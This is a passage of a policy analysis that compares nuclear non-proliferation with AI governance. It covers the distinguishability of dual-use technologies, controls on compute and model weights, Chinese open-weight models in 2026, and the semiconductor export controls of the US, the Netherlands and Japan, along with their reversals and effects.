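Few countries have built nuclear weapons so far, although the number should grow if technology keeps improving and spreading and controls gradually lose their effect. Montgomery explains this by dividing the spread of a technology into four stages, and a programme can run into trouble at any of them. In the first three, a country gets access to the technology, learns to use it and fits it into its existing programme. In the fourth, other governments respond, for example with sabotage, new rules or arms control.

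3D printing could help a country make centrifuge parts from a digital file and avoid some export controls. But the country would still need skilled engineers and special metal powders, and ordering those powders might reveal what it was doing. Printed centrifuges would also produce as much heat as conventional ones, which can help analysts find the building that houses them. Montgomery found no evidence that 3D printing had made the spread of nuclear weapons more likely. Artificial intelligence could similarly speed up the design of parts or help analysts find the factories that make them, although some early systems failed to spot known risks.

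Governments have usually tightened their rules after a failure, as they did after discovering Iraq's programme and Khan's network. Montgomery expects them to do so again if a new technology makes weapons much easier to build. They can only do this if they discover the problem in time and agree on what to do. The small number of new nuclear states also fits Kemp's view that most countries do not want a bomb.

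### Delay, deterrence and prevention

The claim that supplier controls delayed nuclear weapons programmes has the strongest support, because it rests on the records of individual programmes as well as on statistics. Countries that could not import what they needed had to spend years on trial and error, while Israel moved quickly with French help. The length of the delay that controls caused is much less certain. No one knows how fast Iraq would have moved with free access to foreign suppliers, and Pakistan's choice of a difficult design accounts for some of its delay.

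Deterrence worked on some countries that relied on the United States for both nuclear fuel and protection. The evidence for this is good in Taiwan and South Korea but weaker for countries that never started a programme. It is of little use for judging the effect on governments with few American ties, which have been the hardest to stop. The United States now has less nuclear trade to withhold, though it can still threaten to cut off aid, finance or military support.

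The hardest claim to support is that controls alone permanently prevented a country from getting a bomb. Egypt is one possible example. From the 1960s it asked the Soviet Union and then China for sensitive help, and both refused. But France later helped Egypt with reprocessing, according to Kroenig's list. Egypt also had less reason to want a bomb after it made peace with Israel in 1979. At least 21 countries have built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons. The threat of sanctions probably deterred some of them, but a lack of technology cannot be the main reason they stopped.

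## How closely does AI resemble the technologies that were controlled before?

Supplier controls delayed nuclear programmes mainly where a buyer needed equipment it could not make or copy. Only part of AI fits that description. Developers train a model by running algorithms over large amounts of data on thousands of chips. This produces a file of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The chips are somewhat like enrichment equipment, but the weights and algorithms are closer to encryption software.

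### Chips, weights, algorithms and people

AI chips are physical goods that a government can count and stop at a border, and the most advanced come from very few suppliers. But the chips are hard to sort by use. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) points out that weapons in the field mostly need durable chips rather than the fastest ones. A large order of the newest chips is therefore probably not meant for missiles, but it could still be meant for weapons research or for sorting through satellite images.

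Model weights are easy to copy because they fit in a fairly small file. A company that runs a model on its own servers can turn customers away, but a thief needs to copy the file only once. If the company publishes the weights, as developers of "open-weight" models do, it can no longer count the copies or recall them. Users can also adapt a civilian model to military work through fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on specialised data that costs far less than the original training.

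The general methods behind AI models are public, and companies keep secret only the details that give them an advantage. Governments have struggled to restrict this kind of knowledge before. In the 1970s the NSA told an American engineering society that a conference on encryption would break arms export rules. According to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, press reports portrayed the agency as harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings.

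Skilled people are scarce, but their expertise is hard to measure. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that citation counts favour older researchers, and that civil liberties rightly limit what a government can do beyond granting or refusing visas. Expertise also takes years to build, as Abdul Qadeer Khan's customers found.

| Part of AI | Physical? | Countable? | Scarce? | Copyable? | Separable from civilian use? | Closest earlier case |
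|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Poorly | Centrifuges |
| Private model weights | No | With difficulty | Yes | Yes, if stolen | Poorly | Secret centrifuge designs |
| Published model weights | No | No | No | Freely | Poorly | Encryption software |
| Algorithms | No | No | Only the newest | Yes | Hardly at all | Encryption methods |
| Skilled people | Yes | Roughly | Yes | Only by training others | Poorly | Centrifuge engineers |

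### Two variables that shape agreements

Almost every technology has some military use, so calling AI "dual-use" does little to show how hard it is to control. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) replaces that label with two variables, distinguishability and integration.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on four things:

- **Physical properties.** A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks.
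- **Development.** Some weapons come from their own production lines, while others share equipment and methods with civilian goods.
- **Deployment.** A missile in a hardened silo looks different from a space rocket on an open launch pad.
- **Speed of conversion.** If a factory needs years to switch to weapons, other states have time to notice.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. It rises when the technology can do many tasks and becomes cheap enough to spread. Vaynman and Volpe measure military and civilian integration separately, because a technology can be common in the armed forces and rare in the economy. Armies use artillery widely, for example, but civilians need it for little besides controlling avalanches.

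States need more inspection to catch cheating when a technology has poor distinguishability, and that inspection reveals more secrets when the technology is deeply integrated. Suppose two countries agree to ban armed drones. Their factories may build armed and unarmed drones with the same equipment, so satellite pictures cannot show whether either side is cheating. Each would have to admit the other's inspectors, who could learn about its surveillance drones, its wartime production capacity and its companies' trade secrets. Inspections thorough enough to detect cheating would reveal too much for either country to accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of poor distinguishability and deep integration the "dead zone".

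They tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies. Five of these changed character over time, which gives 29 episodes.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects (2 episodes): long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites | Moderate prospects, with limited inspections or none (16 episodes): warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Moderate prospects, with intrusive inspections (6 episodes): nuclear and chemical technology | Worst prospects (5 episodes): cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 |

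Long-range missiles were at first hard to distinguish from space rockets, but this became easier over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets were larger and visibly different. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

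In space technology, by contrast, civilian and military uses became harder to tell apart. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence was confident that it could spot a weapon in orbit. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it or to wreck it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States said the Shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. Those talks failed, as did two more rounds in the 1980s.

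There is good evidence that the technology itself contributed to these failures, though worsening relations between the superpowers could also explain them. The talks stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the two governments still signed a treaty limiting missiles in June 1979.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are as hard to tell apart as those of spacecraft, since one enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. States still accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's army or the rest of its industry. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they did not mention a wider military risk. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors, because a battleship under construction is easy to recognise.

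The evidence for the dead zone is weaker than the number of episodes suggests. It rests on five cases, and one of them is motor vehicles, which states would have little reason to ban. Biotechnology is a partial exception, because states agreed to prohibit biological weapons but had no reliable way to check compliance. The theory therefore seems to explain verified agreements better than agreements in general.

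### Where chips and models belong

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone, because the signs of its purpose are deep inside the software and armed forces and civilian industries will both use the same technology widely. Model weights fit this description well. An inspector who could examine a model closely enough to learn its purpose could probably also learn how to copy it.

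Chips are harder to classify. Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors, which are not weapons in themselves, but they say most of the technologies they excluded would be hard to distinguish and deeply integrated. Hickey rates the distinguishability of computing power as low to medium, compared with low for data and very low for algorithms. That puts chips at the edge of the dead zone, with slightly better prospects for control than models.

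However, a supplier state can restrict chip exports without a treaty or the buyer's agreement to admit inspectors. But because military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, the supplier cannot block military use without blocking much civilian use too. Kot's Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), traces this problem in American policy. From the 1990s, the United States tried to approve sales to China for civilian purposes and refuse those that would significantly help its armed forces. As Chinese companies, the state and the military became more closely linked, American officials lost confidence in that distinction and turned to restrictions on the whole country.

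Kot concludes that distinguishability depends on the buyer as well as the technology. This would help explain why Taiwan's lead in chipmaking worries Washington less than China's progress does. But Taiwan is also an American partner, and it is hard to separate the two explanations by studying one country.

### The argument for controlling computing power

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for thinking that compute, the processing power used to train and run models, is easier to govern than anything else that goes into AI.

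**Compute is detectable.** One American cluster had 20,000 chips in groups of eight, and each group drew 10.2 kilowatts. The whole cluster therefore drew 25.5 megawatts before cooling, enough for tens of thousands of homes. A site like this needs a large building and a power connection, although an owner might hide it underground or inside another industrial plant.

Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect other users. Two users also cannot use the same processing power at the same time. Anyone can use a published algorithm, however many others are using it.

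**Compute is quantifiable.** A regulator can count chips and measure how many operations each performs per second.

**The supply chain is concentrated.** The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces. The American company Nvidia designs more than 90 percent of the graphics processors for data centres.

Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, so a buyer refused by one can try others, unlike a customer for ASML's machines. This comparison slightly overstates how concentrated chip production is, because it compares finished nuclear goods with the stages of chip production that have the fewest suppliers. Less advanced chips, which are still useful for AI, have more makers.

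Civilian and military uses of AI are also hard to tell apart from the outside. A satellite may show that a data centre exists, and its power supply may suggest how many chips it holds, but neither reveals whether those chips are being used to design medicines or missiles. Several proposals for AI treaties start with hardware because verifying a limit on the number of chips doesn't require knowing what they are used for, as verifying a limit on military use would.

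Sastry and colleagues also compare training a model to enriching uranium, with chips as the centrifuges and data centres as the enrichment plants. But chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them as they can nuclear material. A more serious difference is that someone who downloads model weights can skip the expensive training, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still has to make the plutonium or enriched uranium.

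### The argument against the nuclear model

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that these differences are too large for nuclear rules to be a good guide. They argue that AI has many more uses than nuclear technology, and that nothing in AI is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own.

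Nuclear control was harder than this contrast suggests, so on this point AI differs from nuclear technology mostly in degree. Enriched uranium is scarce because enrichment is difficult, not because uranium is rare, and Kemp's research suggests that nearly every state could now build a basic centrifuge. Suppliers of nuclear technology also faced smuggling and rivals who learned to do without them.

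Horowitz and Kahn's point about strategic value is stronger. Even one crude nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner. AI becomes more useful as it improves, with no obvious point at which a country "has" it, so negotiators would struggle to define what a treaty should forbid. But this gradual improvement also makes imperfect controls more worthwhile. A nuclear control that only reduces a country's arsenal from ten bombs to five has largely failed, while a chip control that halves a rival's computing power may still limit what its armed forces can do.

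Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can buy time but would rather put effort into standards and existing institutions, such as the bodies that coordinate civil aviation and telecommunications. These bodies work with technologies that are already widespread, so they could help make AI safer but could not stop a particular state from getting it.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI to nuclear technology. It finds that many use the comparison to describe rivalry between states or to identify policies that would fail for AI, so researchers who make the comparison do not necessarily want to copy nuclear institutions.

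### What three other technologies add

Vermeer compares nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The comparison covers the internet in its early years, when few people saw it as dangerous, and genetic engineering in the 1970s.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risk? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
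| Dual-use? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard to enter the field? | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical items to control? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer treats encryption as the main warning for AI. American export rules probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but determined users got it anyway and American software companies lost sales. The rules also harmed security at home because developers built weak "export-grade" options into their standards. In 2023, researchers were still finding the resulting flaws, in a radio system that emergency services use. Vermeer advises governments to be wary of any policy that depends on controlling software or model weights. The United States has since adopted and withdrawn an export control on model weights.

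Genetic engineering is a more hopeful example. In the early 1970s scientists voluntarily paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in 1975 about 140 people, including a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. The pause held because a fairly small community agreed on the danger. AI developers are more numerous, compete for much more money and disagree about the risks. When a group called for a pause in AI development in 2023, even many of the signatories ignored it.

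Vermeer recommends nuclear-style rules if dangerous AI requires large resources and controllable hardware, and rules closer to those for genetic engineering if it is dangerous but easy to build. By late 2026 both descriptions were partly true. Training the most advanced models still took huge data centres, but anyone could download models that were not far behind.

### Open-weight models in 2026

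Chinese open-weight models were in wide use in the United States by November 2026, when the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation. The users included Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer service, coding and taking inventory. Such models are cheap and easy to customise, and a company can rename one and build it into a product without saying where it came from. Congress once set up a $5 billion programme to remove Chinese equipment from American telephone networks, but nobody has a comparable way to find every copy of a model.

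The committees also reject the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind American ones, at least in cybersecurity. In September 2026 an American AI company reported that a new open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu could build complete tools for breaking into computers. The company judged it comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu was already on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions.

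These claims need some care because the committees' Republican chairs were arguing for new laws and the American company competes with Zhipu. NIST separately called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations, but that does not show it equalled the American one. Five months is also close to the six months that people had assumed. The more important change may be that a capability one developer had held back was now free to download, and that users could remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

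This evidence supports Horowitz and Kahn's doubts about stopping the spread of models, but it fits less well with their claim that AI is "not a weapon at all". In the autumn of 2026, an attacker broke into several large South Korean financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a model developed by DeepSeek.

Better algorithms and hardware also reduce the cost of reaching a given level of ability. Suppose a task needs 10,000 chips today and the number halves every year. A country that can get only 1,000 chips could do the task after four years, when it would need 625. By then a country with 10,000 chips could do something much more demanding. Sastry and colleagues therefore see controls on compute as a way to influence when others get a capability, not whether they get it.

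The Chinese models do not show how fast this cost has fallen. The Chinese state subsidises some developers' computing, and American investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fake accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them. Chinese developers may therefore have caught up partly through access to American models, which American companies can try to restrict.

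Controlling chips also remains useful after a model's weights are public. Running one copy of a large model may take only a few dozen chips, but serving thousands of users takes thousands. Export controls can therefore limit how widely a rival uses a model, even when they could not keep the rival from obtaining it. They do little against a small group of hackers, who need only one copy.

American politicians have responded to Chinese open-weight models partly by trying to compete with them. The committees recommended an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The reasoning is similar to that of Atoms for Peace, under which the United States shared reactors partly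 so that other countries would not turn to the Soviet Union. But a reactor's supplier could withhold fuel if the buyer broke its promises. The developer of an open model lacks this leverage because the model needs nothing further from it once published.

China may be able to gain some influence over how future versions of its models are used. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the US House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Under such restrictions, companies that have built products around Chinese models would have to accept the new terms, switch suppliers or keep using the versions they have already downloaded.

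## How have the United States and its allies controlled AI chips and the tools that make them?

The United States restricts sales to China of powerful AI chips and the machines Chinese companies would need to make their own. Controls on the machines depend on help from the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make equipment that American companies do not. Both countries adopted similar rules in 2023. Since then, the allies have argued over older machines, and the US government has changed its policy on chip sales several times.

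### Who holds each chokepoint

An AI chip passes through several countries before it reaches a data centre. A designer such as Nvidia draws the circuit with specialised software and sends the design to a factory, usually one of TSMC's in Taiwan. The factory coats a disc of silicon with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate to print the circuit, and other machines add thin films, etch away material and check for defects. After many rounds of these steps, a packaging plant joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply it with data quickly.

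A chokepoint is a production stage with so few suppliers that they can deny it to others. The tightest is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest circuits. ASML has a monopoly on it, according to Fortune (2023). ASML and Japan's Nikon both make older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The 2019 market share in the table comes from *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, and several of the toolmakers listed come from CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*.

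| Stage | Main suppliers | How concentrated it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD (US) | Nvidia designs more than 90 percent of graphics processors for data centres |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | One supplier |
| Lithography scanners and steppers of all kinds | ASML, Nikon (Japan) | Dutch and Japanese companies had more than 99 percent in 2019 |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Eleven advanced types had no substitute for American technology in 2022 |
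| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | Three leading suppliers |

Japan is also strong in materials. Its companies dominate the market for high-end photoresists, Che writes in *How US-Japan-Netherlands agreement on chip export restrictions may play out in China*. Chan and Yamaguchi (2026) report in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* that Japanese companies also lead in ultrapure dichlorosilane, a chemical that factories use to deposit thin films.

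### How the October 2022 rules work

Before October 2022, US controls mostly targeted particular Chinese companies on the Entity List, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Many sales to these companies continued under licence. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department reportedly approved more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

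The rules of 7 October 2022 applied to the whole country. They required licences for advanced AI chips and for eleven types of machine that only advanced factories need. They also restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. The rules define an advanced factory by its products:

- **Logic chips**, which carry out calculations, made with 16-nanometre technology or better. Smaller numbers mean newer technology.
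- **Short-term memory** at 18 nanometres or better.
- **Long-term memory** with at least 128 layers.

Many machines can make both old and new chips, so the rules for them depend on the factory. SMIC has made 14-nanometre chips at some sites and 28-nanometre chips at others. An American company may sell ordinary equipment to a 28-nanometre site without a licence, but needs one to sell the same equipment to a 14-nanometre site. Officials review those applications with a "presumption of denial", which in practice is a ban. They judge applications case by case instead if the factory belongs to a company from a trusted country, such as South Korea's Samsung.

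This approach lets American companies keep selling equipment for older chips, but it requires officials to know what each factory makes. The Commerce Department has had difficulty inspecting licensed users in China. A Chinese company can also buy equipment and pass it on to another. In September 2025, the United States listed Chinese companies that it said had supplied controlled tools to SMIC.

### The 2023 and 2024 changes

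Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules by reducing its chips' data exchange speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, which put the new A800 and H800 just outside the controls. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model.

In October 2023 the United States tightened the definition by using total processing performance (TPP). This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation. For example, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has this score:

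300 × 16 = 4,800

The revised rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Without this measure, a company could sell several small, powerful chips in place of one large one. The rule required licences for the A800 and H800, so Nvidia designed the H20, which has less computing power but fast memory, making it better suited to running models than to training them.

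The next update, in December 2024, restricted HBM itself. It also covered 24 more types of manufacturing equipment and three software tools, and added 140 Chinese companies to the Entity List, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). Each update closed a gap only after companies had used it for a year or more. Chinese companies also stockpiled chips and machines whenever they expected new rules.

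### How American rules reach goods made abroad

Most countries' export controls apply mainly to goods that leave their territory. The US foreign direct product rule extends American controls to some goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Under a version of the rule adopted in 2020, a factory in Taiwan that uses American machines to make a chip for Huawei needs an American licence to supply it, even if the chip never enters the United States.

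In 2022 the United States added three more versions of the foreign direct product rule, two of them for advanced computing, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Government Issues Sweeping Controls Relating to Semiconductors, Advanced Computing, and China* (2022). A 2024 update extended the rule to foreign chipmaking machines and to memory that South Korean companies make with American technology.

The foreign direct product rule resembles the consent rights that buyers' governments accept in American nuclear agreements, but it applies to Taiwanese and Dutch companies without their governments' consent. The companies usually comply because they depend on American suppliers and customers. Taiwan publicly supported enforcing the 2022 version, which made enforcement much easier for the United States, although Huawei still managed to have some of its Ascend AI chips made at TSMC.

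### What the United States asked of its allies

The Netherlands blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, at the last minute and under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). By 2022 American officials also wanted commitments that ASML and its Japanese rivals would stop selling China their more advanced DUV machines, and that Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would not sell China substitutes for the American equipment it could no longer buy.

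The second request addressed the problem Gheorghe describes in the nuclear market, where a buyer can turn to another supplier. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace American machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The United States still acted first and alone, because Chinese factories were buying equipment quickly and American officials wanted to show that they would not ask allies to bear costs that American companies had avoided.

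President Biden raised restrictions on exporting chipmaking tools to China with the Japanese and Dutch prime ministers, Fumio Kishida and Mark Rutte, in January 2023. The three governments reached an understanding later that month but kept its terms secret, probably to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation. According to TechSpot's *Netherlands and Japan agree to restrict export of chipmaking tools to China*, the talks had taken two years, partly because the Dutch and Japanese feared harm to ASML, Tokyo Electron and Nikon. Japan had more to lose in one respect, because its toolmakers had larger shares of the Chinese market than their American and Dutch competitors, DIGITIMES reported.

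The Dutch government also needed a legal basis for controlling DUV machines. The Wassenaar list covered lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, but these DUV machines use light of exactly 193, and Russia could veto a change to the list. However, EU law let a member state control unlisted goods on its own if they might contribute to nuclear weapons or missiles. CSIS suggests that this was one reason American officials kept stressing that China used supercomputers to design such weapons.

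Japan's rules took effect in July 2023 and cover 23 categories of equipment. They do not mention China, although Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023) links them to the talks with the United States and the Netherlands. The Dutch rules followed in September. The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, cited national security in the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023).

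| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment covered by national rules | Many advanced tools, plus ordinary tools for advanced factories | Some DUV machines since 2023 and more since 2024; some measurement and inspection tools since April 2025 | 23 categories, including tools for cleaning, deposition, lithography and etching |
| Destinations | Rules aimed mainly at China | All countries outside the EU | All countries, with a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories |
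| Decisions on licences | Presumption of denial for advanced Chinese-owned factories | Case by case | Trade ministry approval |
| Goods made in other countries | Covers many of them | Generally outside the rules | Generally outside the rules |

Japan's simpler procedure covers the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Hogan Lovells. The Netherlands has rules on measurement and inspection tools, according to Techzine. The EU later put advanced chipmaking equipment on its common list, which gave the Dutch policy a European basis.

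### Persuasion, pressure or shared interest?

The Dutch decision on EUV machines in 2019 came mainly from American pressure. The role of pressure in the 2023 agreement is less clear. Dutch and Japanese leaders had their own worries about China's armed forces, and the United States made its request easier to accept by acting first. But the leaders' public statements about security are weak evidence of their motives, because a government has to give a security reason for a national export control whether or not it was pressured into adopting one.

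A Dutch decision in 2024 shows American pressure more clearly. The United States had extended its own rules to some ASML machines that the Netherlands did not control, so ASML needed American permission to export them. In September the Netherlands introduced a licence requirement for the same machines, which let ASML apply to the Dutch government instead, as The Jordan Times' *Dutch match US export curbs on semiconductor machines* explains. The minister again cited security, but the change also returned control of these exports to the Netherlands.

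In its December 2024 update, the United States used the same incentive more openly by exempting countries with similar controls from parts of the foreign direct product rule. An ally could accept American licensing or adopt comparable rules and do the licensing itself. This was less coercive than a simple order, but both options limited sales to China.

In April 2026 Republicans and Democrats introduced the MATCH Act, which would leave allies less choice. It would give countries such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment, according to the bill's Senate sponsors (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The bill covers more deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines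 than the Dutch rules. It would also end maintenance, spare parts and software updates for machines already in China.

ASML earned nearly a third of its revenue in China in 2025. Estimates of its potential losses from the bill range from about $1 billion in servicing to $9 billion in total sales. China could also penalize the company under 2026 decrees against foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

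The Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passed, the Dutch government would ask the United States not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, repeats these remarks from Bloomberg and Reuters and presents them as resistance to American "hegemony".

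The Netherlands still restricts EUV and many DUV machines and has extended its own rules twice. Its dispute with the United States is limited to older machines, servicing and the right to decide for itself. Shared interests therefore seem to explain much of the cooperation on the most advanced tools. U.S. pressure seems to matter more as the controls extend to equipment that earns ASML a lot of money and has many ordinary uses.

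### American reversals on chip sales

While the United States was asking allies to give up sales, it began allowing more of its own. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration stopped exports of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, then reversed the decision three months later. In August it approved sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip on condition that the US government receive 15 percent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service noted that this condition may conflict with the Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports, and with the export control law, which forbids charging for licences.

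The administration also traded away a control on chip-design software. It had imposed a licence requirement in May 2025 and withdrew it in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. Former American officials objected that earlier administrations had refused to bargain over security controls.

Later that year Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip but not Nvidia's best. A rule published in January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. The chips had to pass through the United States so the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

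By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the export of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That was about a quarter of the 3.4 million the two chipmakers had asked to sell, but enough for about 44 clusters of 20,000 chips each. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD were to receive 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent. The Pentagon lists all four as having ties to the Chinese military, though it added some buyers to the list only after Commerce had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

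An approved licence does not mean that a sale took place. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That week the administration restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further limits on sales of older Nvidia chips were needed.

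There are two security arguments for licensing chip sales to China, but neither explains why the government should take a share of the revenue. The Commerce Department defends its licensing as a security policy because applicants must meet additional requirements before it will consider a sale. A government could also reasonably sell older chips and withhold the newest, so that China stays a generation behind. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed staff to approve sales faster.

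The reversals make it hard to call the chip controls a norm, since even the state that wrote them has not applied them consistently. The reversals have also weakened the American case abroad. Dutch critics ask why Nvidia could sell advanced chips to China for a fee while ASML had to give up sales for security. The restriction on EUV machines is easier to call a norm, because ASML has never shipped one to China and the Dutch government has kept the restriction through seven years of changing American policy.

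### Evidence that the controls slowed China

The 2022 rules had some quick effects. Apple dropped the Chinese memory maker YMTC as a supplier, and two months later YMTC began laying off 10 percent of its staff. SMIC also had to cut back some expansion plans, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Direct American exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell 38 percent, from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, although these figures exclude sales through other countries.

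Chinese companies shifted to DUV machines, which they could still buy, and spent more than $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026. More than 300 DUV machines are thought to be running in China. Engineers can print finer circuits with these machines by exposing each wafer several times. Huawei's Ascend chips depend on this method, which costs more and produces more faulty chips than EUV would. The number of machines is only a rough guide to China's output of AI chips, because they also make older kinds of chip.

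The controls have had a less obvious effect on AI models. Chinese models trail American ones in cybersecurity by only about five months, even though China has been under chip controls since 2022. But DeepSeek trained on chips that Nvidia had sold legally, and Chinese developers also used the answers of American models to train their own.

No one has a reliable count of diverted chips, which makes the effect still harder to measure. In November 2026 the United States was investigating whether Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, had diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) alleges that Nvidia's licence applications relied on possible smuggling fronts. Nvidia says its H200 shipments were legal and authorised. If smugglers have moved chips on the same scale as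 the licensed sales, China's difficulties are weaker evidence of what strict controls could achieve.

### Evidence that they sped up substitution

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales only pushes Chinese companies to build their own machines faster. ASML has a commercial interest in this argument, but the reasoning is sound. A Chinese factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to try an unproven Chinese machine, so cutting off sales gives Chinese toolmakers customers, revenue and practical experience. Some critics also fear that a ban on servicing would encourage Chinese engineers to take apart and copy the machines they have.

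John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and sponsored the MATCH Act, replies that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market anyway. China did adopt a policy of self-sufficiency in chips in 2014, long before the broad controls. Yet its imports of American chipmaking equipment more than quadrupled over the next seven years, as its factories still preferred foreign machines when they could get them. The controls probably strengthened an effort already under way.

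The Chinese government has also directly promoted replacing American chips with domestic ones. After the United States approved the H20, Chinese regulators raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another chip Nvidia had designed for China. These actions weaken the argument that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American companies, since its government can limit that dependence whenever domestic chips are good enough.

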